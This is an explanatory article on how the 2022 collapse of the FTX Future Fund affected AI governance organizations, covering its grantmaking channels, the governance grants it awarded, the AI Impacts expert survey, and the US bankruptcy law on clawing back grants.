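# The collapse of the FTX Future Fund and its effect on AI governance organizations, 2022–2023

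## FTX, the Future Fund and AI governance groups in 2022

The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic fund launched in February 2022 by the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Most of the fund's money came from the exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. In its first four months the fund made about $132 million of grants and investments in AI safety, pandemic prevention and other fields its staff thought important for the long-run future. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund stopped operating. Many grantees lost money the fund had promised them, and those who had already received theirs faced the possibility that the bankrupt companies would demand it back.

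Some of these grantees were small organizations that worked on AI policy. The collapse hit this small field just before demand for its work rose sharply. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen days after the bankruptcy filing, and within a few months politicians and journalists were looking for people who had thought about how to govern such systems. It is hard to tell from the headline sums how much the collapse held the field back, because that depends on which groups had received their money, which had other donors, and which paid legal fees.

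### A small field with few donors

An AI governance group is a non-profit or research centre that studies or advocates rules, institutions and policies for AI. Technical safety groups instead use computer science to try to build AI systems that reliably behave as their designers intend. In 2022 governance work ranged from very abstract to fairly practical. Some researchers tried to forecast when highly capable systems would arrive, because a government with five years to prepare should act differently from one with fifty. Others worked on specific plans, such as how rival AI developers could cooperate on safety without breaking competition law. A smaller number of people drafted recommendations and took them to officials, and a few programmes trained newcomers. The Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford and the Legal Priorities Project, which did legal research, were typical of the field.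 The Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington was larger and did related work, though few of its staff shared the others' preoccupation with the very long term.

80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, estimated in December 2022 that about 400 people worldwide worked directly on preventing an existential catastrophe from AI (one that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects). Roughly three quarters of them did technical research, which leaves about 100 for governance, strategy and advocacy. The governance figure is uncertain. 80,000 Hours calculated it in three ways, with means of 151, 100 and 81 full-time workers, and the widest range ran from 51 to 359. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) also gives about 100 non-technical workers for 2022 (and about 500 for 2025), but the two counts are not independent, since 80,000 Hours drew partly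 on an earlier version of the same work. Both counts also leave out most people who worked on discrimination, privacy or other present-day effects of AI.

AI governance groups had few sources of funding in 2022. Most gave away their papers and advice, so they relied on donations, and most donors who cared about the subject had ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many of its members came to AI through longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists argue, roughly, that the future could contain vastly more people than are alive now, and that an event that ended human civilization or locked it into a bad state would prevent those people from existing or make their lives worse. Even a small reduction in the chance of such an event would therefore matter a great deal, and many longtermists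 think advanced AI is one of the more likely causes. Someone who rejects any of these steps has much less reason to fund research on AI catastrophes, and few large donors outside the movement funded it in 2022.

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the largest funder of AI governance groups and had made grants in the field since about 2015. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded mostly by the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, gave much less. The Long-Term Future Fund made smaller grants, often to individuals, and got about 40% of its money from Open Philanthropy in 2022. A group that Open Philanthropy turned down had few other funders to apply to.

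Funding was also modest. In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, 80,000 Hours estimated that around $50 million was spent on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020, and only part of that can have gone to policy work.

### The Future Fund and its three channels

The new fund planned to give at least twice that amount in 2022, though spread over many causes. *Announcing the Future Fund* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022), posted on 28 February, said the fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. Some later press accounts turned this into $1 billion at a rate of $100 million a year, a much slower plan. The fund's areas of interest included AI, biological risks, better institutions, economic growth, relations between great powers, and effective altruism itself.

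The fund brought a great deal of new money to the field, but its leaders had close ties to the field's existing funders. Nick Beckstead, who had earlier made grants at Open Philanthropy, was its chief executive. The other founding members were Leopold Aschenbrenner, William MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan, and Avital Balwit had joined by June. MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, had helped found effective altruism and co-founded 80,000 Hours. In *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen recommended the fund and called Aschenbrenner "a driving force" behind it.

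The FTX Future Fund also did little to diversify where the money came from. Its launch post described Bankman-Fried as having set out at 20 to "earn to give", that is, to make as much money as possible in order to donate it. The post also listed Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh as major contributors to the foundation. All three were senior people at FTX or at Alameda Research, the trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned, so all four donors depended on the same two companies.

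The foundation had other programmes, including one for climate projects and, according to the EA Forum's *FTX Foundation* entry, one for global poverty and animal welfare. The Future Fund was by far the most ambitious. Its team said its main goal for 2022 was to test ways of giving away money at large scale, and it tried three. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reported the results to date; the averages in the last column are calculated from its figures.

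| Channel | Grants and investments | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | about $31M | about $185,000 |
| Open call | 69 | about $27M | about $390,000 |
| Staff-led | 25 | about $73M | about $2.9M |
| All | 262 | about $132M | about $500,000 |

AI of every kind, technical research included, took about $20 million of the total.

**Regranting** was an unusual part of the Future Fund's grantmaking. The fund gave outside individuals budgets from which to recommend grants, then screened their recommendations. Manifund, a funding platform that later ran a similar programme, credits the Future Fund with pioneering the model. The reasoning was that a large funder does not know most of the people worth funding, but a hundred well-connected people together know many of them. The fund began with about 20 regrantors in February and had more than 100 by early April, with budgets from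 $100,000 to a few million dollars each. It set aside more than $100 million for a trial of about six months. It paid regrantors according to how much they granted and how good the grants looked, and part of the pay depended on whether the fund later backed projects they had started.

Regrantors who recommended a grant usually had an answer within 72 hours. In one case Beckstead and colleagues approved a grant within 24 hours so that a law student could turn down a law firm and work on biosecurity policy instead. The screening was deliberately narrow. In *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022), the team told prospective regrantors that it would check recommendations mainly for the risk that a project would do harm, conflicts of interest, and whether the grant fitted the foundation's charitable mission and tax-exempt status. By June the team was also describing a check for "community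 effects". The program was meant to rely on regrantors' judgment, so the team did not promise to reassess whether each project was a good idea. It was less willing to approve money for organizations that EA funders already supported, because it wanted to find new things to fund. It did not publish the regrantors' names, so people seeking grants probably had to know a regrantor or know someone who did.

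The Future Fund team liked the results of its regranting. It estimated that it would have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, even without giving special weight to the regrantor's judgement. More than half the regrantors had made no grants, while a few had used up their budgets and received more. These are the funder's own assessments after four months, and the team said several of them were too early to trust.

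The open call was closer to ordinary philanthropy. The fund published a list of project ideas, gave applicants three weeks to apply and received more than 1,700 applications. It funded 69 of them, or 4%. First reviewers thought that 20% deserved fairly close consideration, and the fund accepted 18% of those. Recipients included SecureBio, which got $1.2 million to hire staff for work on pandemic defences. The team had hoped to attract technology founders from outside its usual circles, but mostly did not. It judged that its other activities produced more than twice as much value for the time spent, and put off any further open call.

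**Staff-led grants** were those the team found itself. There were 25, and they made up more than half the money. The largest of the published examples was $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, another grantmaker, to distribute to nuclear weapons policy and other longtermist work. The Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented high-school students, got $5 million. The team had expected that the best of these projects would largely have found funding anyway, and it had seen no evidence against this. If it was right, the largest grants were also the easiest for other donors to replace. However, the team wrote this in a year when money seemed plentiful. In *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*, MacAskill (2022) discussed how much the movement's funding had grown and called for "judicious ambition" in using it.

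Across all three channels, 41 grants of $500,000 or more accounted for $109 million, while the 119 grants below $50,000 totaled about $2 million. Many of the small grants went to students and people changing careers. The fund's failure therefore stranded a few dozen organizations with large budgets to fill and a much larger number of individuals for whom $20,000 might be the summer's income.

All of this screening was of the recipient. A few university offices tried to check the donor because their own rules required it. In questions under the launch post, administrators at University of California campuses asked for the foundation's full name, address and charitable status, and one at Irvine wrote that the university had been unable to confirm that the foundation was a tax-exempt charity. These were routine requests, and nobody there was predicting a bankruptcy, but the identity of the legal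 entity that had sent the money later mattered a good deal.

The fund kept making grants after June, and its final total is uncertain. EA Forum's *Future Fund* entry gives a total of around $100 million, less than the fund's own count for its first four months. The June figures are better documented, though they may include money that grantees had not yet received when the fund collapsed.

### November 2022

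The collapse took about ten days. On 2 November, the news site CoinDesk reported on the balance sheet of Alameda Research. According to the summary by Reynolds (2022) in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, Alameda held far too much of its wealth in FTT, a token that FTX itself had created. This was dangerous because FTT had value only as long as people trusted FTX. If they stopped, Alameda's assets would shrink just when it most needed them.

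On 6 November the head of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that his company would sell its FTT. The price fell, and FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. By 8 November FTX had stopped paying them, unable to do so because billions of dollars of customers' money had gone to Alameda. Binance offered to buy FTX that day and dropped the offer the next day.

On Thursday 10 November all five members of the Future Fund team resigned. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer do their work or process grants, and that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses behind the foundation. They condemned any deception that FTX's leaders may have engaged in. They also wrote that there were probably many committed grants that the fund would be unable to honour, and that they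 would try to answer grantees' questions in their personal capacities. Teddy Schleifer, a journalist who covered wealthy donors, posted the letter on Twitter and called it "a holy-shit moment in the world of effective altruism" (Gizmodo, 2022).

FTX, Alameda and more than a hundred related companies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on Friday 11 November, and Bankman-Fried stepped down as chief executive. Court-supervised managers took control of what was left, and their duty was to FTX's creditors, most of them customers who could not get their deposits back. Grantees who had planned on another instalment had to find the money elsewhere. Those who had already been paid also worried about clawbacks, in which a bankrupt company's managers sue to recover money it paid out before it failed. A year later a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

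OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

### The demand for AI policy work in 2023

It took the rest of the winter for the political effect to show. An author of *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which had asked people in the field about their priorities before ChatGPT came out, later remarked that the release and the events after it had "majorly changed the landscape" and opened "various policy windows". Four public events of 2023 mark the change:

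- On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.
- On 16 May Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a subcommittee of the US Senate that the government should regulate powerful AI models, and proposed an agency to license them.
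- On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, which had itself received FTX money, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories.
- On 1 and 2 November the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI systems.

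## What the Future Fund paid for in AI policy and governance

AI governance groups got only a small part of the Future Fund's money. They received about $1.4 million by a strict count of the grants it made public, or about $4.6 million by a looser count, out of the $132 million it had committed by June 2022. Most of its AI money went to technical research. The much larger sums reported in the press in late 2022 were mainly a single investment in an AI company.

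### How the fund divided its AI money

Beckstead and colleagues sorted the fund's first 262 grants and investments by subject. AI accounted for 76, more than any other subject, but its total of about $20 million ranked third, behind effective altruism itself ($34 million) and biological risks ($30 million). AI grants averaged about $260,000, roughly half the average for the fund as a whole. Sixty of them came through regranting and 15 through the open call. The fund's own staff found the remaining one, worth about $5 million.

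The June figures do not split AI into technical and policy work, but the fund also published short descriptions of many grants. A copy of these from 27 July 2022 has 112 entries. Fourteen are grants for technical research on AI safety, worth about $9.1 million in total. Six are for training and career support in the same field (about $1.2 million) and six are for prizes and competitions (about $0.6 million), which brings the total for the three groups to roughly $11 million.

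The largest AI grant was a $5 million regrant to Ought, a quarter of the fund's AI money. Ought was a non-profit building Elicit, a research assistant based on a language model. It hoped that people could supervise powerful AI systems more reliably by checking each step of the systems' work than by judging only the result. Cornell University got $1.5 million for the mathematician Lionel Levine and his students to work on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Smaller grants included $490,000 for a nine-week summer course for up to 100 students and $250,000 in prizes for finding tasks at which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Little of this work would have helped an official decide in 2023 what an AI law should contain.

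### Counting the governance grants

Only three entries mention AI together with policy or governance. A wider count includes groups and projects that worked on law, policy or forecasting and had some connection to AI, even where the fund's description does not mention AI.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose, according to the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | $1,000,000 | Two staff on skilled immigration and AI policy for three years |
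| Olle Häggström, Chalmers University of Technology | $380,000 | Research on existential risk and AI, with outreach and policy work |
| Everett Smith | $35,000 | A policy retreat on governing AI |
| **Narrow count** | **$1,415,000** | |
| Legal Priorities Project (two grants) | $1,180,000 | Running costs, legal research, new hires and a summer institute |
| Simon Institute | $820,000 | Work with the United Nations on existential risks |
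| Rethink Priorities | $700,000 | Research and projects on humanity's long-term prospects |
| AI Impacts | $250,000 | A survey of AI researchers |
| Essay contest | $137,500 | Essays on existential risk in US cost-benefit rules |
| Good Ancestors Project | $75,000 | Research and community building in Australia |
| **Wider count** | **$4,577,500** | |

The narrow count is 1.1% of $132 million and the wider count is 3.5%. Even the narrow count overstates spending on AI governance, because its first two grants also covered other subjects. The only listed grant devoted entirely to AI governance was $35,000 for a retreat.

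The wider count depends on judgement. The Legal Priorities Project, which lost a main funder when FTX failed, did legal research on several long-term risks, and its essay contest was about how US agencies should weigh existential risks of any kind when they assess a regulation. But one could reasonably add three more entries: $480,000 for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that worked on skilled immigration and biosecurity; $320,000 for ALTER, which wanted to recruit academics to AI safety and to policy on biological risks; and $272,000 for a quantitative model of AI risk. These would bring the total to about $5.6 million, still a little over 4%.

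These sums were small for the fund but substantial for the field. The federation's grant was meant to pay for two people for three years, or about $170,000 per person per year. At that rate, $4.6 million would fund about 27 person-years of work. 80,000 Hours estimated that the whole field had roughly 100 people.

The list is also incomplete. Its 112 entries add up to about $91 million, so at least 150 grants from the June total, worth some $41 million, are missing. It omits the one staff-led AI grant and the $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety received from FTX. It also omits $1.25 million that the Alignment Research Center, a technical safety group, disclosed in *Funding from FTX* (2022). Some grants came too late for the July copy, including a $30,000 regrant towards a mathematical research retreat, which Topos Institute's *Statement on Topos and the FTX Foundation* (2022) dates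 to August.

These gaps probably do not hide a large governance programme. If the technical research, training and prizes came to $11 million and the staff-led grant to $5 million, only about $4 million of the AI total is left for the three governance grants and everything else. The calculation fails if the staff-led grant was itself for governance, and it leaves out any grants that the fund filed under another subject, as it may have done with the Legal Priorities Project.

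Money that passed through intermediaries is harder to trace. Longview Philanthropy had $15 million to distribute, and the Centre for Effective Altruism had nearly $14 million for conferences, student groups and other activities. Some of this may have reached people who worked on AI policy then or later.

The total may be low partly because the regranting programme, which most AI grants came through, favoured new recipients. Many established AI governance groups already had money from EA funders in 2022. Neither the Centre for the Governance of AI nor the Center for Security and Emerging Technology is on the list.

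The listed sums are amounts awarded, not necessarily paid. The Deep Dive reported in *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* that some recipients were still without the money months later. The results of each grant therefore have to be checked individually.

### Three policy organizations after the collapse

The largest grant in the narrow count was $1 million, awarded to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organization founded in 1945 by Manhattan Project scientists. The grant covered both AI and immigration, which are connected because many of the people who build AI systems in the United States come from abroad, and visa rules affect how many of them can stay. It is unclear how much of the money the federation had received by November 2022.

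Open Philanthropy also funded the Federation of American Scientists' immigration work. It had already given the federation $600,000 over two years for high-skilled immigration policy, and it followed this with $1,011,000 over another two years. In *High-skilled Immigration Policy*, the federation listed among its projects an effort to strengthen the International Entrepreneur Rule, which helps foreign founders set up companies in the United States. Open Philanthropy's descriptions of the two grants do not mention AI.

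In September 2024, 22 months after the bankruptcy, the Federation of American Scientists announced a $1.5 million grant from the Future of Life Institute for an 18-month project on how AI affects nuclear weapons, biosecurity, military autonomy and cyber security (*FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus*, 2024). The Future Fund had chosen a different subject. The federation may have found other money for AI policy in the meantime, but the collapse is more likely to have reduced its work on AI than its work on immigration.

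The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva had more at stake. It tried to bring researchers on existential risk together with diplomats and UN officials, and it raised only about $156,000 in its first year. In a review of that year, the institute reported that it had asked EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds within effective altruism, for about $600,000 in six proposals and received $46,000. The funders worried mainly that a new organization with ambitious public plans had little record of avoiding harm. They agreed to support a minimal version of the institute, on condition that it seek no other grant above 100,000 Swiss francs until March 2022. By that spring, one founder had a guaranteed salary only until June, and the other was keeping a university job to support himself.

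The Future Fund's award of $820,000 was more than five times the institute's first-year income. The institute had drawn up three budgets:

- about $650,000 to employ the two founders full-time for two years
- about $4.3 million for a team to work until 2025 on *Our Common Agenda*, a 2021 report by the UN Secretary-General that introduced existential risk into the UN's plans
- about $8.6 million to add specialist teams for biosecurity and AI governance

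Only the most expensive plan included AI governance, and the award covered little more than the cheapest one. The founders preferred to work on risks in general, partly because they thought this suited international diplomacy better and made them look less partisan.

Whether this was a good use of money depends a lot on one's view of the UN. The institute argued that no single country could deal with the main existential risks, so somebody had to bring research to the places where countries negotiate. A commenter on the review doubted that the UN mattered much, because New START, the treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons, had come about outside the UN framework and the Biological Weapons Convention had a tiny budget. He still thought a grant made sense as a gamble that might do a lot of good.

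EA Forum's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* lists the $820,000 as money the institute had "received" by July 2022, but this may be the amount awarded rather than the amount paid. The same entry lists more than $380,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, over half of the smallest budget, so the institute probably had enough to keep going in some form even if part of the FTX money never came.

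The Simon Institute did keep going, and it moved towards AI. It held three workshops on the future of the UN, where AI governance emerged as a priority for the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on shared principles for digital technology. In early 2023 it read other organizations' proposals for the compact and wrote its own to fill the gaps, according to its *GDC submission*. When the first draft of the compact came out the next year, the institute wrote a seven-page response, which Schmidt (2024) warmly recommended to others in effective altruism in *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI*. This recommendation is some evidence of good work but very weak evidence of influence on diplomats. The institute has since narrowed its focus to AI governance, according to EA Forum, so it did not become the kind of group this field needed until after the Future Fund had gone.

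The collapse changed which research was worth doing for Rethink Priorities, a research organization that also studied animal welfare and global health, apart from what happened to the $700,000. The head of its General Longtermism team wrote that the change in funding had "significantly affected" the team's strategy for 2023. The team had been looking for "megaprojects", very large projects that longtermist donors could pay for, and these now seemed less relevant. Rethink Priorities also saw new research questions in the FTX crash itself, and thought it might well continue to develop new longtermist projects.

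### AI Impacts and the 2022 expert survey

A survey of AI researchers reached more readers in 2023 than any other project on this list. AI Impacts, a small group that studies the future of AI, had helped run a version in 2016. The Future Fund announced a regrant of up to $250,000 to repeat the survey, analyse the answers and publish them.

For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some of them partial, between 12 June and 3 August 2022, a response rate of 17%. Most questions were almost identical to those in the 2016 survey, which makes the two sets of answers easier to compare.

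In one set of questions, respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2059, assuming no major disruption to science. In 2016 the date was 2061, so the expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 37. AI Impacts warned that 2059 was probably too early as an overall estimate because it left out answers to a similar question about the automation of all jobs, which had produced much later dates in 2016.

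The survey's figures on human extinction became famous. Respondents had to assume that such machines would exist and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%, the same as in 2016, and the mean was 14%. Of the respondents, 48% gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance, and 25% gave it a 0% chance.

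Because "extremely bad" is vague, the team also asked some respondents one of two more precise questions. One group gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power by humanity. The other group gave a median of 10% that this would happen because humans were unable to control advanced AI. One person couldn't consistently hold both views, because the second outcome is one way the first could happen and so can't be more likely. AI Impacts suggested that chance differences between the two groups, or a known tendency to judge a more specific story as more probable, could explain the result.

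In the same survey, 69% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research more priority than it did, up from 49% in 2016. The question's examples of such research included policy work.

Journalists began citing the survey soon after ChatGPT came out. By late May 2023, AI Impacts had listed nine articles and interviews from that year that cited it, five of them in *The New York Times*. One was a March 2023 essay by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors, who wrote that half of more than 700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI. This is close to what the survey found, but it combines different questions. The 48% who gave at least 10% answered the vaguer question about "extremely bad" outcomes, and only some respondents saw either of the questions that mentioned disempowerment.

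The journalist and author Sebastian Mallaby praised the survey in a Twitter post of 25 March that upcarta reproduces, but called it "not quite consistent with" Harari's essay, without saying where the two differed. A more basic reason for caution is that more than four in five of the people contacted did not answer. If those who worried about AI were keener to reply, the results exaggerate the worry in the field. AI Impacts itself noted that small changes in wording could move the answers a lot. A separate survey by Zhang and colleagues, with a similar question, had found a median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome. Skill at building AI systems also may not make someone good at forecasting their effects on humanity decades later. The survey is good evidence that concern about extinction was common among the researchers who replied, but much weaker evidence of how likely extinction is.

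Mallaby also quoted a line at the end of the survey page that thanked the Future Fund "for funding this project". The line was wrong by then. Stewart and Grace (2022) had reported in AI Impacts' December 2022 annual update that the expected grant never arrived because FTX collapsed. AI Impacts later changed the acknowledgement, which now thanks the fund for encouraging the project and notes that it did not pay in the end. The $250,000 in the wider count was therefore awarded but never paid, and excluding it lowers that count to about $4.3 million.

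The survey went ahead anyway because it was cheap and AI Impacts had other donors. Paying participants cost around $30,000, and Stewart and Grace invited anyone who wanted the "moral credit" for that sum to get in touch. The group had recently received $546,000 from Jaan Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and nearly $365,000 from Open Philanthropy. It had grown from two full-time staff to seven during 2022 and had five to eight months of funding left, so it was seeking another $395,000 to $895,000 to get through 2023. Longterm Wiki's *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* also lists a $345,000 grant from Open Philanthropy for an expert survey, without specifying the edition.

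The Future Fund still deserves some credit for the survey. Its staff had urged AI Impacts to do it, and the expectation of a grant may have made it easier to start. But the fieldwork ended three months before FTX failed, and journalists still used the results after the bankruptcy.

### The $530 million in press reports

A much larger figure for FTX's AI funding circulated after the bankruptcy. In December 2022 the education company DeepLearning.AI, citing *The New York Times*, wrote in *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organizations, and that much of it might have to be returned.

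Of this, $500 million was an investment in Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. It made up most of a $580 million funding round, led by Bankman-Fried, that Anthropic announced in April 2022. The sum appeared alongside grants to safety researchers, presumably because Anthropic presented itself as concerned with safety, but the company was raising money to build and study AI models. The investment was separate from the Future Fund's $132 million and did not pay for a think tank or a policy researcher.

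Excluding Anthropic, about $30 million went to roughly 70 organizations, an average of a little over $400,000 each. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* also gives $30 million as the Future Fund's total for AI safety. The June 2022 figure was $20 million, and the difference may be grants and promises from the following months. Governance grants, on the wider count, are less than 1% of the $530 million.

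Unlike a grant, the investment also left FTX with an asset it could sell, its shares in Anthropic. The FTX companies still held the shares when they went bankrupt, and the FTX estate later sold them for the benefit of creditors.

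## How a bankruptcy estate can reclaim grants, and what the FTX estate did

A charity that had done nothing wrong could still have to repay its FTX grant, because under US bankruptcy law a recipient's honesty is often no defence against a clawback. For up to two years, grantees could not be sure they would be able to keep the money.

### Why an honest recipient can owe money

The law is meant to protect creditors. Suppose a company owes its customers $100 and has only $60. If it gives $10 to a charity, the customers have $50 left to share, however well the charity spends the gift. Whether a gift can be reclaimed therefore depends mainly on what the company got in return, and much less on what the recipient knew. A Senate report printed with the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* traces the idea to an English statute of 1570.

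In March 2024 the bankruptcy court appointed an independent examiner, Robert J. Cleary, to review the investigations into FTX. Cleary (2024) recounts in *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* that FTX had publicly promised its foundation at least 1% of its revenue from fees. The grants actually came from various bank accounts, several of which mixed customers' money with the companies' own.

A clawback usually starts with a demand letter, though the estate can skip this and file a complaint. The charity can then settle or defend itself. If it ignores the complaint, the court will probably enter a default judgment against it. The estate can also pursue subgrantees, contractors and others who received the money from the charity, so a group could face a claim even if it never dealt with FTX.

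### Preference claims

A preference claim stops a failing company from choosing which of its creditors to pay. The estate has to show that:

- the company transferred its own property to a creditor, or for a creditor's benefit
- the payment was for a debt the company already owed
- the company was insolvent at the time, which the law presumes for the last 90 days before the filing
- the payment fell within those 90 days, which for FTX began on 13 August 2022
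- the creditor got more than it would have received in a liquidation

Preference claims require an existing debt, so it is doubtful whether they apply to pure gifts, which nobody owes before making them. But a grantee with a signed, binding agreement was arguably owed each instalment, so paying it settled a debt. A stronger legal right to the money therefore made it easier to call the payment a preference.

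A grantee could also argue in its defence that it gave FTX "new value" at about the same time as the payment, that the payment was made in the ordinary course of both sides' affairs, or that FTX was still solvent. The new value defence looked weak. A federal appeals court had explained in 2004 that this defence exists because a fair exchange leaves the debtor's estate no smaller, but charitable work adds nothing to the estate. A multi-year grant is also hard to describe as an exchange made at one time. The other two defences depended on when FTX got into financial trouble, which outsiders did not know in November 2022.

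Customers who had withdrawn deposits shortly before the bankruptcy could also argue that they had only taken back their own property, a possibility that Debevoise's *Can Crypto Debtors Claw Back Pre-Bankruptcy Transfers?* (2023) notes. A grantee could hardly make that argument.

Lawyers disagreed about how likely grantees were to have to return money. Within days of the filing, Open Philanthropy's managing counsel wrote on the EA Forum that the bankruptcy process would "probably ask" anyone paid since about 11 August to return some or all of the money. One reader replied with notes from a call with other lawyers, who thought preference claims were "very unlikely" to apply to Future Fund grantees. The reader took this to mean a probability of less than 10%, but warned that the notes might be wrong.

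Another reader pointed out that the two views were compatible, because a demand letter costs little and the estate's lawyers had good reason to send one even where they might lose in court. This reader was still sceptical of anyone who put the chance below 10% without giving reasons or citing cases. The counsel was right that the estate would ask for grants back. It is much harder to judge whether the estate would have won, because a settlement leaves the legal question open.

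### Fraudulent transfer claims

Fraudulent transfer claims suited grants better and, despite the name, do not require fraud by the recipient. Section 548 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code gives an estate two grounds for such a claim, both covering transfers made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing.

An estate can reclaim a payment by showing that the company made it with "actual intent to hinder, delay, or defraud" its creditors. It can also claim constructive fraud, which requires no bad intent. For that, the estate has to show that the company received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return and was in financial trouble. This means that the company was insolvent at the time, became insolvent because of the payment, had too little capital for its business, or expected to run up debts it could not pay.

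The estate has more to prove here than in a preference case. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *The Trustees Power to Avoid Fraudulent Transfers*, the law does not presume insolvency, so the estate must prove it on the balance of the evidence. Intent to defraud requires stronger, "clear and convincing" proof.

A recipient who acted in good faith can keep the money only to the extent that it gave the company value in exchange. The statute defines value as property or the settlement of a debt. A policy paper published for the public's benefit is neither, even if the grant was made to fund it. A grantee could argue that FTX was buying a good reputation and received one, but would then have to persuade a judge that the reputation was worth about as much as the grant.

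A grantee with a binding agreement had a better argument, because settling a debt counts as value. But section 548 also lets an estate cancel obligations that a company took on for too little in return, so the estate could challenge the agreement itself. If the payment was recent, the estate could bring a preference claim instead.

US law protects some charitable donations from claims of constructive fraud, but this exception did not help FTX's grantees much. It covers donations of up to 15% of the donor's gross annual income, or more if the donor usually gave more. It applies only if the donor is a natural person, and the bankrupt FTX entities were companies. It also does not apply if the estate can prove actual intent to defraud.

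The textbook chapter *Fraudulent Transfers* explains that bankruptcy trustees often use state law through another section of the code, and Germain's *Enhancing the Estate* notes that state law can reach further back than the federal two years. This made little difference for Future Fund grantees, because the fund was less than a year old when FTX failed and all its grants fell within the federal period.

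A grantee's defense could depend on which legal entity had paid. If an FTX company gave money to the foundation and the foundation passed it on, the grantee was a later recipient. The law protects later recipients who took the money in good faith, for value, and without knowing that the first transfer could be challenged. This gave some grantees an extra argument, but they would still have had to show that they gave something of value in return.

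### A hypothetical grantee

For example, FTX might have promised an AI governance group $1 million, paid it $300,000 in June 2022 and $200,000 in September, and failed before paying the other $500,000.

| Money | Preference claim | Fraudulent transfer claim |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 paid in June | No, too early | Possible |
| $200,000 paid in September | Possible, if it settled an existing debt | Possible |
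| $500,000 never paid | Nothing to recover | Nothing to recover |

To recover the June payment, the estate would have to prove either that FTX was already in financial trouble that month or that it meant to defraud its creditors. The estate could bring both kinds of claim for the September payment, but it could collect the money only once.

The unpaid $500,000 could make the group a creditor in the bankruptcy. If its agreement was binding, FTX owes it the money. Because the group has no collateral, it can file only an unsecured claim for a share of whatever the estate has left. Open Philanthropy's counsel told grantees they might have such claims but warned that there might be nothing left to pay them. The estate could also object that FTX was promised nothing in return for the money. If only the foundation made the promise, the group's claim might be against an entity with no money of its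 own.

Now suppose the group had spent $350,000 by November. It has $150,000 in the bank and could face a demand for $500,000. It can't responsibly sign a year's employment contract with that money, even if it thinks the demand will probably never come.

### Neither spend it nor send it back

Posts on the EA Forum urged grantees not to spend FTX money if they could avoid it, since those who spent it might still have to repay it from other funds. Open Philanthropy's counsel described the bankruptcy as a multi-year process and suggested that people use the forced wait to think.

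Many people wanted to return the money at once because they believed it belonged to FTX's customers. *The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks* argued for helping the estate recover grants, though its author later added a warning, in capital letters, never to follow such advice from non-lawyers. The piece's main point of reference was a 12 November post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who argued that people should not harm themselves by returning pay for work they had already done. The two positions are closer than they look, since Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with money that people had earned and spent, and a group with an untouched grant was in a different situation.

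Grantees had legal reason to be cautious because returning money does not by itself end a claim. The counsel called it crucial to get a release of claims, a document in which the estate gives up any further demand over the same grant. Without one, a group that sent money to the wrong FTX entity might have to pay again. Giving an equal sum to another charity did not protect a grantee either, as the estate warned. The timing of a repayment could also affect taxes. One commenter thought that a self-employed American who received a grant in 2022 and repaid it a year later might owe payroll taxes on money they no longer had.

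Waiting was fairly cheap, because the estate said it would seek interest only from the date it sued. Grant recipients also had some reason to hope for leniency. After Bernard Madoff's investment fraud collapsed in 2008, the trustee dropped or never filed 533 clawback suits because of hardship to the defendants. He settled with the charity Hadassah for about 58% of the disputed sum so that a non-profit hospital would not have to close. But his benchmark for recipients who had acted in good faith was 95%.

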